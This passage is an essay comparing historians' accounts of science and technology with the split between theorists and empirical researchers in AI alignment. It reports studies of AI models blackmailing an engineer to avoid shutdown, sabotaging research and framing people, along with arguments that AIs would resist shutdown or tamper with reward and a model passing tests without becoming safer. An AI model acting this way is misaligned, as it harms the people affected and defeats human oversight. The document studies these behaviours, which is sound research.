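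Arts and Melluso tried to avoid relying on citations. They listed phrases that first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody", and searched for them in patents. Ninety-six percent of patents contained at least one. This supports the applied-science view less than it appears to, because the phrases were old. The average phrase was 46 years old when an inventor used it, while the average paper that a patent cited was only ten years old. An inventor who writes "polypropylene" may have found the material in a supplier's catalogue. Most of the science in patents therefore seems to be old and common knowledge, as Price believed, though he seems to have underestimated the smaller share that comes from recent results.

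The phrases also show knowledge moving from patents to scientific papers. Citation counts largely miss this movement because, as *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes, scientific papers seldom cite patents. Of the phrases that occurred in both kinds of document, 43 percent appeared in a patent first. One was "interleukin-7", the name of an immune-system protein. The company Immunex introduced the term in a 1988 patent application that described how to produce the protein, and 997 scientific papers later used it. Some of the 43 percent must be ordinary technical vocabulary that happened to appear in a patent first, so the share is at best a rough guide to how much knowledge moved this way.

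All these studies use papers to represent science and patents to represent technology, but a link between a paper and a patent isn't the same as knowledge passing between communities. If a university chemist patents a compound and cites her own article, no knowledge has passed from one person to another. Rose and colleagues found that a cited paper was 13 percentage points more likely to be among the closest matches when one of the inventors had written it, so some of the closest links between science and technology are within one person's own work.

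### People who work on both sides

In a 1992 essay, Kranakis called working lives of this kind "hybrid careers" and treated them as one way science and technology interact. Examples include Navier, who appears in her study of suspension bridges; Heaviside, who worked in the testing room of a telegraph cable before joining the Royal Society; and Pupin, who sold a patent while he was a professor.

Someone with a hybrid career can transfer more knowledge than a gatekeeper who passes on answers from articles. Heaviside could tell which terms in an equation mattered on a real telegraph line, which would have been hard without both his mathematics and his years of cable work. If much of each community's knowledge is tacit, the only reliable way to transfer it may be for people to move between the communities.

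Biomedical patents offer some support on a larger scale. *Not like the others*, by Schaper, Arts and Veugelers, matches the inventors on companies' patents to the people who wrote scientific articles. Inventions by people who had recently written top papers had more influence on later technology than inventions by people who had written less prominent papers or none. These inventors were also more likely to draw on the newest science. This is what one would expect if they carried knowledge across, but they may also just be unusually able, and the companies that hire them probably have better laboratories.

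A person can cross between the two communities without bringing much knowledge along, as the inventor Charles Brush did. Brush made a fortune from electric lighting in Cleveland in the late nineteenth century and then took up physics. Eddy's *Technologists Talking Back* describes how Brush joined the American Philosophical Society, read papers at its meetings and published his physical theories in journals such as *Science*. Research science was becoming more exclusive, which would normally have kept an inventor on the margins. Eddy attributes Brush's access to changes in how people saw science, in scientific institutions, and in industry's support for research and higher education.

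His theories did less well. In 1898 Brush announced that he had discovered a new gas, lighter than hydrogen, which he named etherion. The chemist William Crookes thought it was probably water vapour. Brush later proposed that waves in the ether cause gravity, and physicists did not adopt this theory either. Money and fame could get him an audience but not acceptance of his results, which is some evidence that physicists still applied their own standards. It is weaker evidence that they rejected him for being an inventor, since most physicists who propose new theories of gravity also fail.

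Brush wanted recognition as a physicist, on physicists' terms. If success in lighting had counted as success in physics, he would not have needed to publish on gravity. His case therefore supports Layton's idea of two rankings better than the idea that the boundary had dissolved.

### Trading without shared aims

Most engineers and scientists who work together never change careers. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, explained how they collaborate in *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of the instruments of particle physics. He borrowed the idea of a trading zone from anthropology. Two peoples can exchange fish for cloth without agreeing on what either is for, or even on why to trade. They need only local rules for the exchange and, often, a simplified language, or pidgin.

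One of Galison's cases is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists worked beside radio engineers. Radar sets used waveguides, hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves. At a bend or junction, the electric and magnetic fields become very complicated. A physicist could in principle calculate them everywhere from Maxwell's equations, but the engineers wanted to know how much of the wave would get through and how much would bounce back, in a form they could combine with calculations for the rest of the set.

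The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger learned to give engineers results they could use without following his calculations. He solved the field equations for a waveguide junction, then expressed the result as an equivalent circuit, a small arrangement of imaginary coils and capacitors that would have the same effect on the wave. The circuit diagram served as a pidgin between the two groups, since engineers could treat it as a component while Schwinger understood it as a summary of a solution to Maxwell's equations.

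Galison argues that working with engineers on radar influenced Schwinger's later physics. After the war, Schwinger worked on the quantum theory of light and electrons, where calculations gave infinite answers. He separated the quantities that experimenters can measure from details of the theory that they cannot reach, and he later connected this approach with his work on waveguides. Other physicists solved the same problem without having designed radar, so the engineering habit can't have been necessary. Still, this is an example of a method, rather than a device or a measurement, passing from engineers to a highly abstract theorist.

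On Galison's account, then, two communities can borrow from each other without becoming less divided. The radar engineers did not start to rank field theory above working radar sets, and Schwinger went back to fundamental physics when the war ended. But a trading zone can change the people in it if the trade goes on long enough. Linguists find that children who grow up with a pidgin turn it into a full language, a creole, and Galison thinks something similar happens when students train in a trading zone from the start. They may acquire their own journals and their own idea of good work, and so become a third community.

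Galison thought trading zones also occur within science. Most of *Image and Logic* concerns groups within physics: theorists, experimenters and instrument builders, each with its own training and sense of what makes a result convincing. Theorists and experimenters could agree on a particular measurement without agreeing on what an electron is. By Layton's tests of training and standards, some of these groups look almost as separate from one another as physicists do from engineers, though all of them would call themselves scientists.

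## Theorists and empirical researchers in AI alignment

The theorists and experimenters Galison described disagreed about what an electron is, but they were studying the same particles. Alignment researchers don't always share a subject, since the theorists study idealized agents and the empirical researchers study existing AI models. The best-known branch of alignment theory is agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what an agent is and how it should make decisions.

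### How many people are in each group

Empirical researchers far outnumber theorists. By one estimate, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The table shows the total staff of organizations in some of the main areas.

| Area | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | about 120 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do and tend to do) | 100 |
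| Safety of language models | about 80 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Other theoretical research | 4 |

Most of the rest worked at organizations that do several kinds of research, most of it empirical. By these figures, theorists make up about 2 percent of the field.

The figures are rough. The person who compiled them found organizations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. One organization appears twice, with 10 people and with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there replied that it had about 18, and that the list left out many academics and Chinese groups. The estimate also puts each organization under a single heading, which probably hides some theorists. Timaeus, for example, is listed under interpretability, though its head of research is a mathematician.

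Even so, there can't be very many theorists. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. According to *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), leading machine learning researchers met in London on 2 and 3 March, so nobody could have attended both events in full.

A 2022 study by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found a similar division in what alignment researchers write. They used software to group alignment texts by similarity, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes the five clusters they found. Agent foundations fell into a cluster of foundational work. Research on language models and interpretability fell into a second cluster, which the team called tool alignment, and research on AI systems that act in an environment fell into a third, agent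 alignment. The other two clusters were value alignment and AI governance.

This kind of software produces clusters even when topics blend together. *Ten Hard Problems* lists the same work on adversarial training under both tool alignment and agent alignment. The clusters also consist of texts rather than people, so someone who proves a theorem one year and runs an experiment the next would appear in two of them. The study predates ChatGPT, after which experiments on language models multiplied.

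### What theorists produce

Some theorists mainly produce definitions. The most ambitious is AIXI, a model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could work through every program, but theorists can still prove things about it.

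Other theorists prove theorems about much simpler situations. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised, a machine has a plan but doesn't know how much its user would like it. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to the user. Going ahead is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the user knows the plan's true value, the user will allow the plan when it is worth 6 and press the switch when it is worth −4, for an average of 3. In general, where u is the value of the plan and E means the average,

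E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

so a machine that aims only at what the user wants never loses by leaving the switch in the user's hands. But the theorem assumes that the user judges correctly. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 3 − 5p, and once p exceeds 0.4 the machine would do better to ignore the switch. Theorists are still working on the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a 2026 conference paper that extends it to several agents.

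There are also impossibility results. One concerns agents that choose actions to maximize reward given everything they have observed so far. Under a few assumptions, designers cannot find a scheme of rewards that reliably teaches such an agent what they want, because a capable enough agent will learn to interfere with the reward itself.

Theorists often argue about such results in online forums. When AIXI Labs, a new research organization, announced its plans in 2026, a reader brought up this result and objected that it concerns the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, usually in short episodes and after a model has learned from a lot of human writing. The agents in the proof never had to treat reward as a signal, so the reader was not surprised that they ignored what it was meant to convey. The proof still holds, but the reader questioned whether its assumptions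 describe any AI system that people are likely to build, which no further proof could settle.

### A theorem about complexity

Recent mathematics by Edmund Lau illustrates how a theoretical result comes about. It starts from a problem with the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that describes the data in the fewest bits. The description consists of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the data, encoded using the model. A standard formula allots ½ log₂ n bits to each parameter, where n is the number of data points, because more data makes it worthwhile to state each parameter more precisely. With a million data points, that is about 10 bits per parameter.

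The formula assumes that changing any parameter changes the model's predictions, which is often false for neural networks. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, only the product affects its predictions, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6. The formula counts 20 bits for the two parameters, but 10 bits are enough to specify the product.

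Lau's version replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ, so the leading term in the number of bits becomes λ log₂ n. In the example, λ is ½ rather than 1, which gives the right answer of 10 bits. In a large network, λ depends on which solution training found, so it measures how complicated that solution is.

According to the University of Sydney, this work came from Lau's doctoral thesis and appeared in a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. Lau presented it at the university on 20 November 2025. Its link to alignment is a hypothesis that the geometry behind λ reflects the algorithm a network has learned. If so, mathematicians might eventually be able to understand and constrain what happens inside large models. But the theorem would be correct even if the hypothesis were false, and Lau could finish the work without anyone changing a model.

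### Who pays the theorists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was for many years the main employer of agent foundations researchers. In 2017 it also began a separate research programme. By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had concluded that this programme had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. MIRI also announced in the update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, according to a reader who quoted it in a discussion of MIRI's plans (2024).

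The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said in its newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided to part ways. In August a member of the team, Abram Demski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant.

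MIRI did not conclude that the team's work had been bad. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" but thought that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The employee added that donations had more recently paid for technical governance work and a book.

Theorists now depend on grants and small organizations. AIXI Labs has support from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from many donors, and from the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Alignment Project offers computing power and grants of up to £1 million in fields from computer science to cognitive science, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). AIXI Labs has a core team of three, including Hutter, according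 to an advertisement on AcademicJobsOnline that offers a new researcher £120,000 to £160,000 a year. Its research fellows receive about £5,000 to £10,000, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Another new theory project, Principia, advertised for two or three fellows on six-month contracts in a notice on Matt Dellago's LessWrong page.

Empirical organizations can raise much more than these theory groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces more money for one mainly empirical nonprofit than the theory groups could easily spend. Experiments on large models need expensive computers, while a theorist's largest cost is usually a salary, so the difference doesn't show that funders neglect theory.

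AIXI Labs is moving toward experiments. It wants to adapt its best theoretical ideas to agents built on language models, and it has advertised for someone who can design and run experiments as well as learn the mathematics. Its founder, Cole Wyeth, has also turned from curiosity-driven agent foundations toward more direct safety research because he now thinks superintelligent AI may arrive quite soon, the same worry that led MIRI to drop its theorists. He admits that his earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions.

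### What empirical researchers produce

Empirical researchers design training methods, build tests, and run experiments to find out why a model misbehaves. At AI companies, they also contribute to system cards, the reports a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks, and safety test results.

Some of their experiments are meant for people outside the field. In one well-known test, researchers at Anthropic put models in fictional situations where they could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, and some models did. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying that the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

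AI systems already do part of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five AI agents that work in parallel on a single fault in a model. Each agent reads a shared survey of earlier work, proposes a method, trains the model and submits it to a separate evaluator, then uses the results to try again. A run lasts up to 48 hours. The agents need a benchmark, a standard test with a score, to tell whether a method has worked, and an agent trying to find a better definition of agency would not have one.

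### From the blackmail test to a released model

The blackmail test led to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered three explanations for why the company's Claude 4 models had failed the test. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have rewarded blackmail by accident. Training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its first stage of training, which it had learned from a huge body of text that includes many stories about dangerous AIs.

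They came to favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training had been conversations with a user, while in the test Claude worked on its own with software tools. Claude also misbehaved more often in a version of one test that gave the AI a different name, as one would expect if it was treating the situation as a story about some other AI.

The obvious remedy was to train Claude on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples, measuring their size in tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

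| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

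In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This set was far smaller and much less like the test, yet it worked as well as the largest one. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. So examples of good advice were not enough by themselves, and the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a great deal.

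Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one comparison. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training by reward. This is some evidence against the first two explanations, which imply that later training should have made things worse.

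Anthropic has used these techniques in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which misbehaved in none of the blackmail-style tests. But the company also improved its training in other ways at the same time, so the released models' results don't show how much each technique contributed. The controlled experiments are better evidence of that, though they used smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

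Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, was trained directly on situations like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues considered such training risky because it can make a model pass the test without making it much safer. They give more credit to a method that improves results on a test it was not designed for.

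### What companies publish and what they keep back

Anthropic publishes much of this research on its own website. For May 2026 alone, its *Alignment Science Blog* lists *Teaching Claude Why*, along with a study of another training method and a new test of the systems that monitor AI models. *Teaching Claude Why* reports failures as well as successes, explains how the team made its best training examples, and includes the instructions the team used to improve Claude's answers.

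But an outsider could not repeat the work exactly. Most experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic has offered to the public without publishing their parameters. The experiments also relied on Anthropic's own training systems and tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that implementation details may matter in ways they have not documented. Their account appeared in May 2026, about six months after the release of Opus 4.5, so the company had used the techniques for some time before other researchers could read about them.

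Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or lose the shares they had earned. OpenAI's executives then told former employees they would not enforce these terms.

Theorists have kept secrets too, but for a different reason than the profit motive Dasgupta and David describe. MIRI made its research closed by default because its leaders feared that publishing it could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. AIXI Labs plans to publish openly. Its founders think superintelligent AI will probably arrive too soon for their theories to speed it up much.

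### Where each group looks for approval

Theorists have had trouble finding a place to publish. Many of them post essays on the Alignment Forum, which replaced the Agent Foundations Forum in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Posting there is fast, but the founders of a new journal complain that only the most popular posts get careful expert criticism. The Alignment Journal argues that older journals seldom have expertise in the alignment literature, and that machine learning conferences overvalue short-term improvements in what models can do. *An Alignment Journal*, an earlier announcement, adds that theoretical work often has the wrong "shape" for such conferences because it doesn't raise benchmark scores.

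The founders have an interest in showing that the field needs their journal, but they are also putting money into it. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to have a reviewer write a public summary of each paper's strengths and weaknesses. They tried this on a smaller scale with the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at about $850 a paper.

The journal's rules are the clearest statement of what earns respect among theorists. The Alignment Journal wants claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, an impossibility result or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Its editors will usually reject the following without review:

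- papers that present a new benchmark or dataset
- tests of what models can do or tend to do, without a theoretical advance
- reports of what someone found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training techniques that rest on no clear principle and whose main support is that they work

This list covers a large part of what empirical researchers produce. The journal does welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models, so *Teaching Claude Why* might qualify because of its experiments on causes. But the journal's editors also mark down results that other researchers can't easily reproduce, which would count against most work on a company's private models.

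### Whom employers want, and who moves

Employers have mostly wanted people who can run experiments. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, conducted 31 interviews with leading people in the field in the winter and spring of 2024. Kidd reports in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* that the interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders, and that each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who improve a method step by step. Connectors link abstract ideas to experiments and sometimes open up new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough about the research to manage and recruit the people who do it. The table shows which types each kind of employer wanted most, according to MATS.

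| Employer | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors, the type closest to theorists, appear only once, in second place. This may reflect the available jobs more than the value of the work, since the interviews took place just as the main employer of theorists was preparing to lay them off. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody outside MATS can check how it combined them. MATS later repeated the exercise with a wider range of organizations and described the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. About 18 months after the first report, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that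 training more amplifiers was now the easiest way to strengthen the field.

Some senior researchers have done both theoretical and empirical work. Paul Christiano originated the standard method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, and later became head of AI safety at a US government institute. Geoffrey Irving has led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He now helps run a nonprofit that uses automation for theoretical and empirical research. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in pure mathematics, is on OpenAI's safety team. All three advise the Alignment Journal, whose founders want to bring academics, company researchers and independent researchers together, so its advisers probably move between groups more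 than most people in the field.

Other researchers change employers without changing the kind of work they do. Fortune (2024) reported that several safety researchers had left OpenAI, including Kirchner, who had mapped the alignment literature in 2022, and Jan Leike, who said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a piece that the two wrote with others for Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026.

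### Ngo's definition of alignment research

This variety makes it hard to say what counts as alignment research. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks it can't be defined as work that makes AI systems better aligned rather than more capable, because the same work often does both. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models both more obedient and more useful. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since those who expect alignment to be very hard regard much of the existing research as useless or harmful.

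Ngo proposed defining alignment research by two traits instead. Such research focuses on the worst things a model might do, however rarely, rather than on its average performance. It also tries to understand the model's internal reasoning, rather than only making the model work or describing its behaviour. The table gives his examples.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
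| Engineering | Making models larger | Training on human feedback | Resisting deliberate attacks |
| Study of behaviour | Study of how training optimizes models | Helping people supervise work they can't easily check | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do |
| Study of internal reasoning | Finding human concepts inside models | Working out a model's internal mechanisms | Agent foundations |

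Ngo classes work near the bottom right as alignment research and work near the top left as capabilities research, with a gradual change between them. He thinks most machine learning research is neither, because it improves models only at narrow tasks. He admits that where he places each field is subjective.

*Teaching Claude Why* is hard to place in this table. It aimed to change how a product behaves, which is engineering, but it also investigated why the model misbehaved and tested rival explanations. The table also treats agent foundations as the clearest case of alignment research, although only about one in a hundred people in the 2025 estimate worked at organizations devoted to it. This assumes that studying ideal agents helps explain how real models reason, which the reader who objected to AIXI Labs' plans doubted.

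## Does the historians' division fit alignment research?

People who know alignment research well disagree about which of its researchers are the scientists. One view is that the theorists are the scientists and the experimenters are the engineers. Another is that both groups are scientists and the engineers are among the people who train and sell models. Jacob Steinhardt thought the division was between engineering and philosophy. Adam Shimi doubted that anyone in the field could rely on the usual methods of either science or engineering.

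### Theorists as the scientists

The best case for calling theorists the scientists is based on whom people admire, which is where Layton would have looked. On LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on alignment appeared, a programmer complained that the site's heroes were scientists such as Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman. The programmer preferred builders like John Carmack, who wrote the software behind early three-dimensional video games, and Jeff Dean, who built much of Google's search system. One reader replied that Carmack was probably nowhere near the level of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, while another put Carmack many levels above Pearl.

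These replies closely resemble the views of Rowland and Brunel, but they come from one discussion among a few people, not all of whom worked on alignment. The Alignment Journal's preference for general results is better evidence, because it affects what theorists can publish. The employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted experimenters rather than theorists.

The labels fit what each group does much less well. Scientists check their theories against observations, and nobody can observe AIXI. The Anthropic researchers who studied blackmail compared three explanations of why their models misbehaved, which is ordinary scientific work. Herbert Simon distinguished science, which studies how things are, from engineering, which is concerned with how they ought to be. The off-switch theorem concerns how someone ought to design a machine, so by Simon's distinction the theorist is doing engineering and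 the experimenter is doing science.

A philosopher of science who works on AI safety instead placed the division between the race to build powerful AI, which is engineering, and the attempt to make it safe, which is science. On this view, theory usually comes first in science, and work in which it doesn't is engineering. The history is doubtful, since scientists have often measured things long before they could explain them. But the idea of looking for the engineers outside alignment research is more promising.

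### Two kinds of scientist

In physics, theorists and experimenters are both scientists, although Galison found that they needed trading zones between them. Some alignment theory has the same relation to experiment, because it deals with training methods that companies use now. Roth's outline for a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, starts with training on human feedback, which it treats as a problem of combining many people's preferences.

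Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The standard training method gives each answer a single score and teaches the model to produce answers that score well. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If every comparison comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, which hides the disagreement. An experimenter could then measure how often real users disagree in this way.

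Machine learning researchers had already argued over whether they were doing science. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, and used his speech to say that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy and glass-making, but said they also thought they could make gold. He didn't mind alchemy in photo-sharing software, but he objected to it in health care and in systems that shape public debate. He asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, so he was not siding with theorists against experimenters.

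Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He replied that engineers had usually built things before anyone had a theory of them, as with the steam engine and thermodynamics. He said the field had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because researchers preferred methods with tidy theory. Historians of technology had used the steam engine in much the same way to argue against the view that technology is applied science. LeCun's examples show that engineers can succeed without theory, but they do less to answer Rahimi's worry about what happens when a system built that way fails and nobody knows why.

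A similar quarrel later divided people who all do experiments. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts. In 2025 it found that a much simpler detector was better at spotting harmful requests. That December the team argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge their progress by measurable tasks, instead of treating a complete account of how a network works as the goal.

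Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that complete understanding was still worth pursuing. An honest model and one pretending to be honest may behave identically, so researchers may have to look inside the models to tell them apart. Gao also expected knowledge of mechanisms to carry over better to future models, which may be very unlike today's. He thought researchers could measure their progress toward complete understanding.

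An engineer designing turbines would probably side with Nanda, and a physicist with Gao. So the difference that historians describe between knowing and doing does appear in alignment, but it divides experimenters from each other, since neither Nanda nor Gao was defending agent foundations.

The Anthropic team that studied blackmail also developed training techniques for the company's products, so it did both science and engineering. This is evidence against the idea that the engineers work separately from the scientists. The comparison with physics also fits only some theorists. A theorist who proves something about training on feedback shares a subject with the experimenters, but one who studies AIXI does not.

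### Engineering and philosophy

In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt (2022), a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, called the two common approaches to AI risk Engineering and Philosophy. Engineering starts from existing systems and looks for faults that are already serious or likely to get worse. Philosophy starts from very advanced systems and relies on abstract arguments and thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense. Work like AIXI falls under Philosophy, so Steinhardt's division does not label it a science.

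Both sides worry about systems with the wrong objective, but for different reasons. The engineer has seen what Facebook's recommendation system did, while the philosopher has a general argument and thinks the result could threaten humanity's existence. They disagree more about unfamiliar situations. If a self-driving car fails on a kind of road it has never encountered, the philosopher tends to assume that more data will fix it, and worries more about situations where humans couldn't provide the right data even in principle.

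According to Steinhardt, committed engineers think Philosophy is confused, and committed philosophers think most Engineering has nothing to do with long-term safety. He estimated that the typical machine learning researcher has about zero percent sympathy for Philosophy. This is one person's impression, though he sympathized with both sides. His account describes two opposed rankings as clearly as anything Layton found.

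Steinhardt started out as an engineer and ended up dissatisfied with both approaches. Machine learning systems have gained new kinds of ability as they have grown, so he argued that engineers should expect future systems to fail in ways that no present system does, and should give some weight to thought experiments. He disagreed with Philosophy mainly because he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a great deal about later ones. A reader objected that all his evidence of sudden change came from Engineering. Steinhardt replied that he thought neither approach was inferior, and that researchers should move from about 5 percent philosophy to closer to half.

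Steinhardt's labels have the advantage of capturing the difference in subject matter. Vincent Conitzer, who runs a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* whether researchers go back and forth "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. He also offers a good example of what Steinhardt meant by Philosophy. He compares an AI that asks people for feedback on its decisions to a family that asks its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can choose between dinner and the park, but it can't understand the question about moving, and even after the move it will have little idea what happened. This argument didn't come from an experiment on a current model, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would refute it.

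"Philosophy" is a poor name for theorems, though, because anyone who knows some algebra can check the off-switch result, while philosophers have argued about free will for centuries. "Engineering" doesn't quite fit either. Another reader complained that the people Steinhardt had in mind turn every safety problem into a machine learning research problem, whereas real safety engineering draws on many disciplines.

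### A disease that has not appeared yet

In 2021 Shimi compared alignment research to trying to cure a disease that does not exist yet. Nobody can collect data on such a disease or test a drug against it. Scientists learn by testing predictions, and engineers learn by trying a solution, seeing how it fails and trying again. At the time nobody could do either with a human-level AI system. Shimi added that such a system might be so dangerous that its makers would get only one chance.

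He thought alignment researchers should keep using science and engineering but also borrow from other fields, because the methods of science and engineering lose their usual guarantees when researchers can apply them only to stand-ins for the real problem. His favourite of these other fields was theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time they need.

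One of his examples is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being shut down. Alex Turner and colleagues made this precise by counting goals. In a simple case, a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers to these outcomes as their values to the machine, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. So for three quarters of the possible goals, the machine does best by staying on, whichever four numbers are used.

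Shimi compared this to smoothed analysis, a way of showing that the inputs that make a fast algorithm slow are so rare that a small change avoids them. In both cases people learn what is typical without observing anything. But developers don't choose goals at random, and Shimi pointed out that a critic could attack the argument by showing that developers aim for the exceptions.

Shimi's account explains much of how alignment researchers argue. Both groups draw conclusions about the systems they fear by comparing them to something else, either an ideal agent or a current model, and each can see the weakness in the other's comparison. But Shimi was writing about methods, and a shortage of evidence doesn't by itself divide people into two communities.

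### The argument over evidence

The next year Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. He argued that fields without a steady supply of new evidence rarely make progress. They split into schools, each with a charismatic founder, and the schools elaborate their arguments against one another for decades. He thought this was probably already happening in alignment.

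Part of Millidge's explanation is that errors accumulate when nothing outside the argument corrects them. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step argument has about a 35 percent chance of being right throughout, and a twenty-step argument about 12 percent. He also cited the steam engine, which Watt greatly improved in the 1760s, some fifty years before Carnot began a theory of its limits. The only clear case Millidge could find of a major advance by reasoning alone was Einstein's general theory of relativity.

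Millidge proposed that researchers get the missing evidence by deliberately training small models to deceive people or pursue goals of their own, and then studying them safely. He still wanted theory, because waiting fifty years for an explanation could be fatal with superintelligent AI.

Theorists could reply that the evidence may come from the wrong systems. Earlier in 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend to many new kinds of problem while its good behaviour did not. A training method could then work on every weak model and fail on the first strong one. Millidge accepted that if this was true, and nobody could confine a strong system long enough to study it, the outlook was very bad. So he and the theorists disagreed less about the value of evidence than about how far results on weak models carry over to strong ones.

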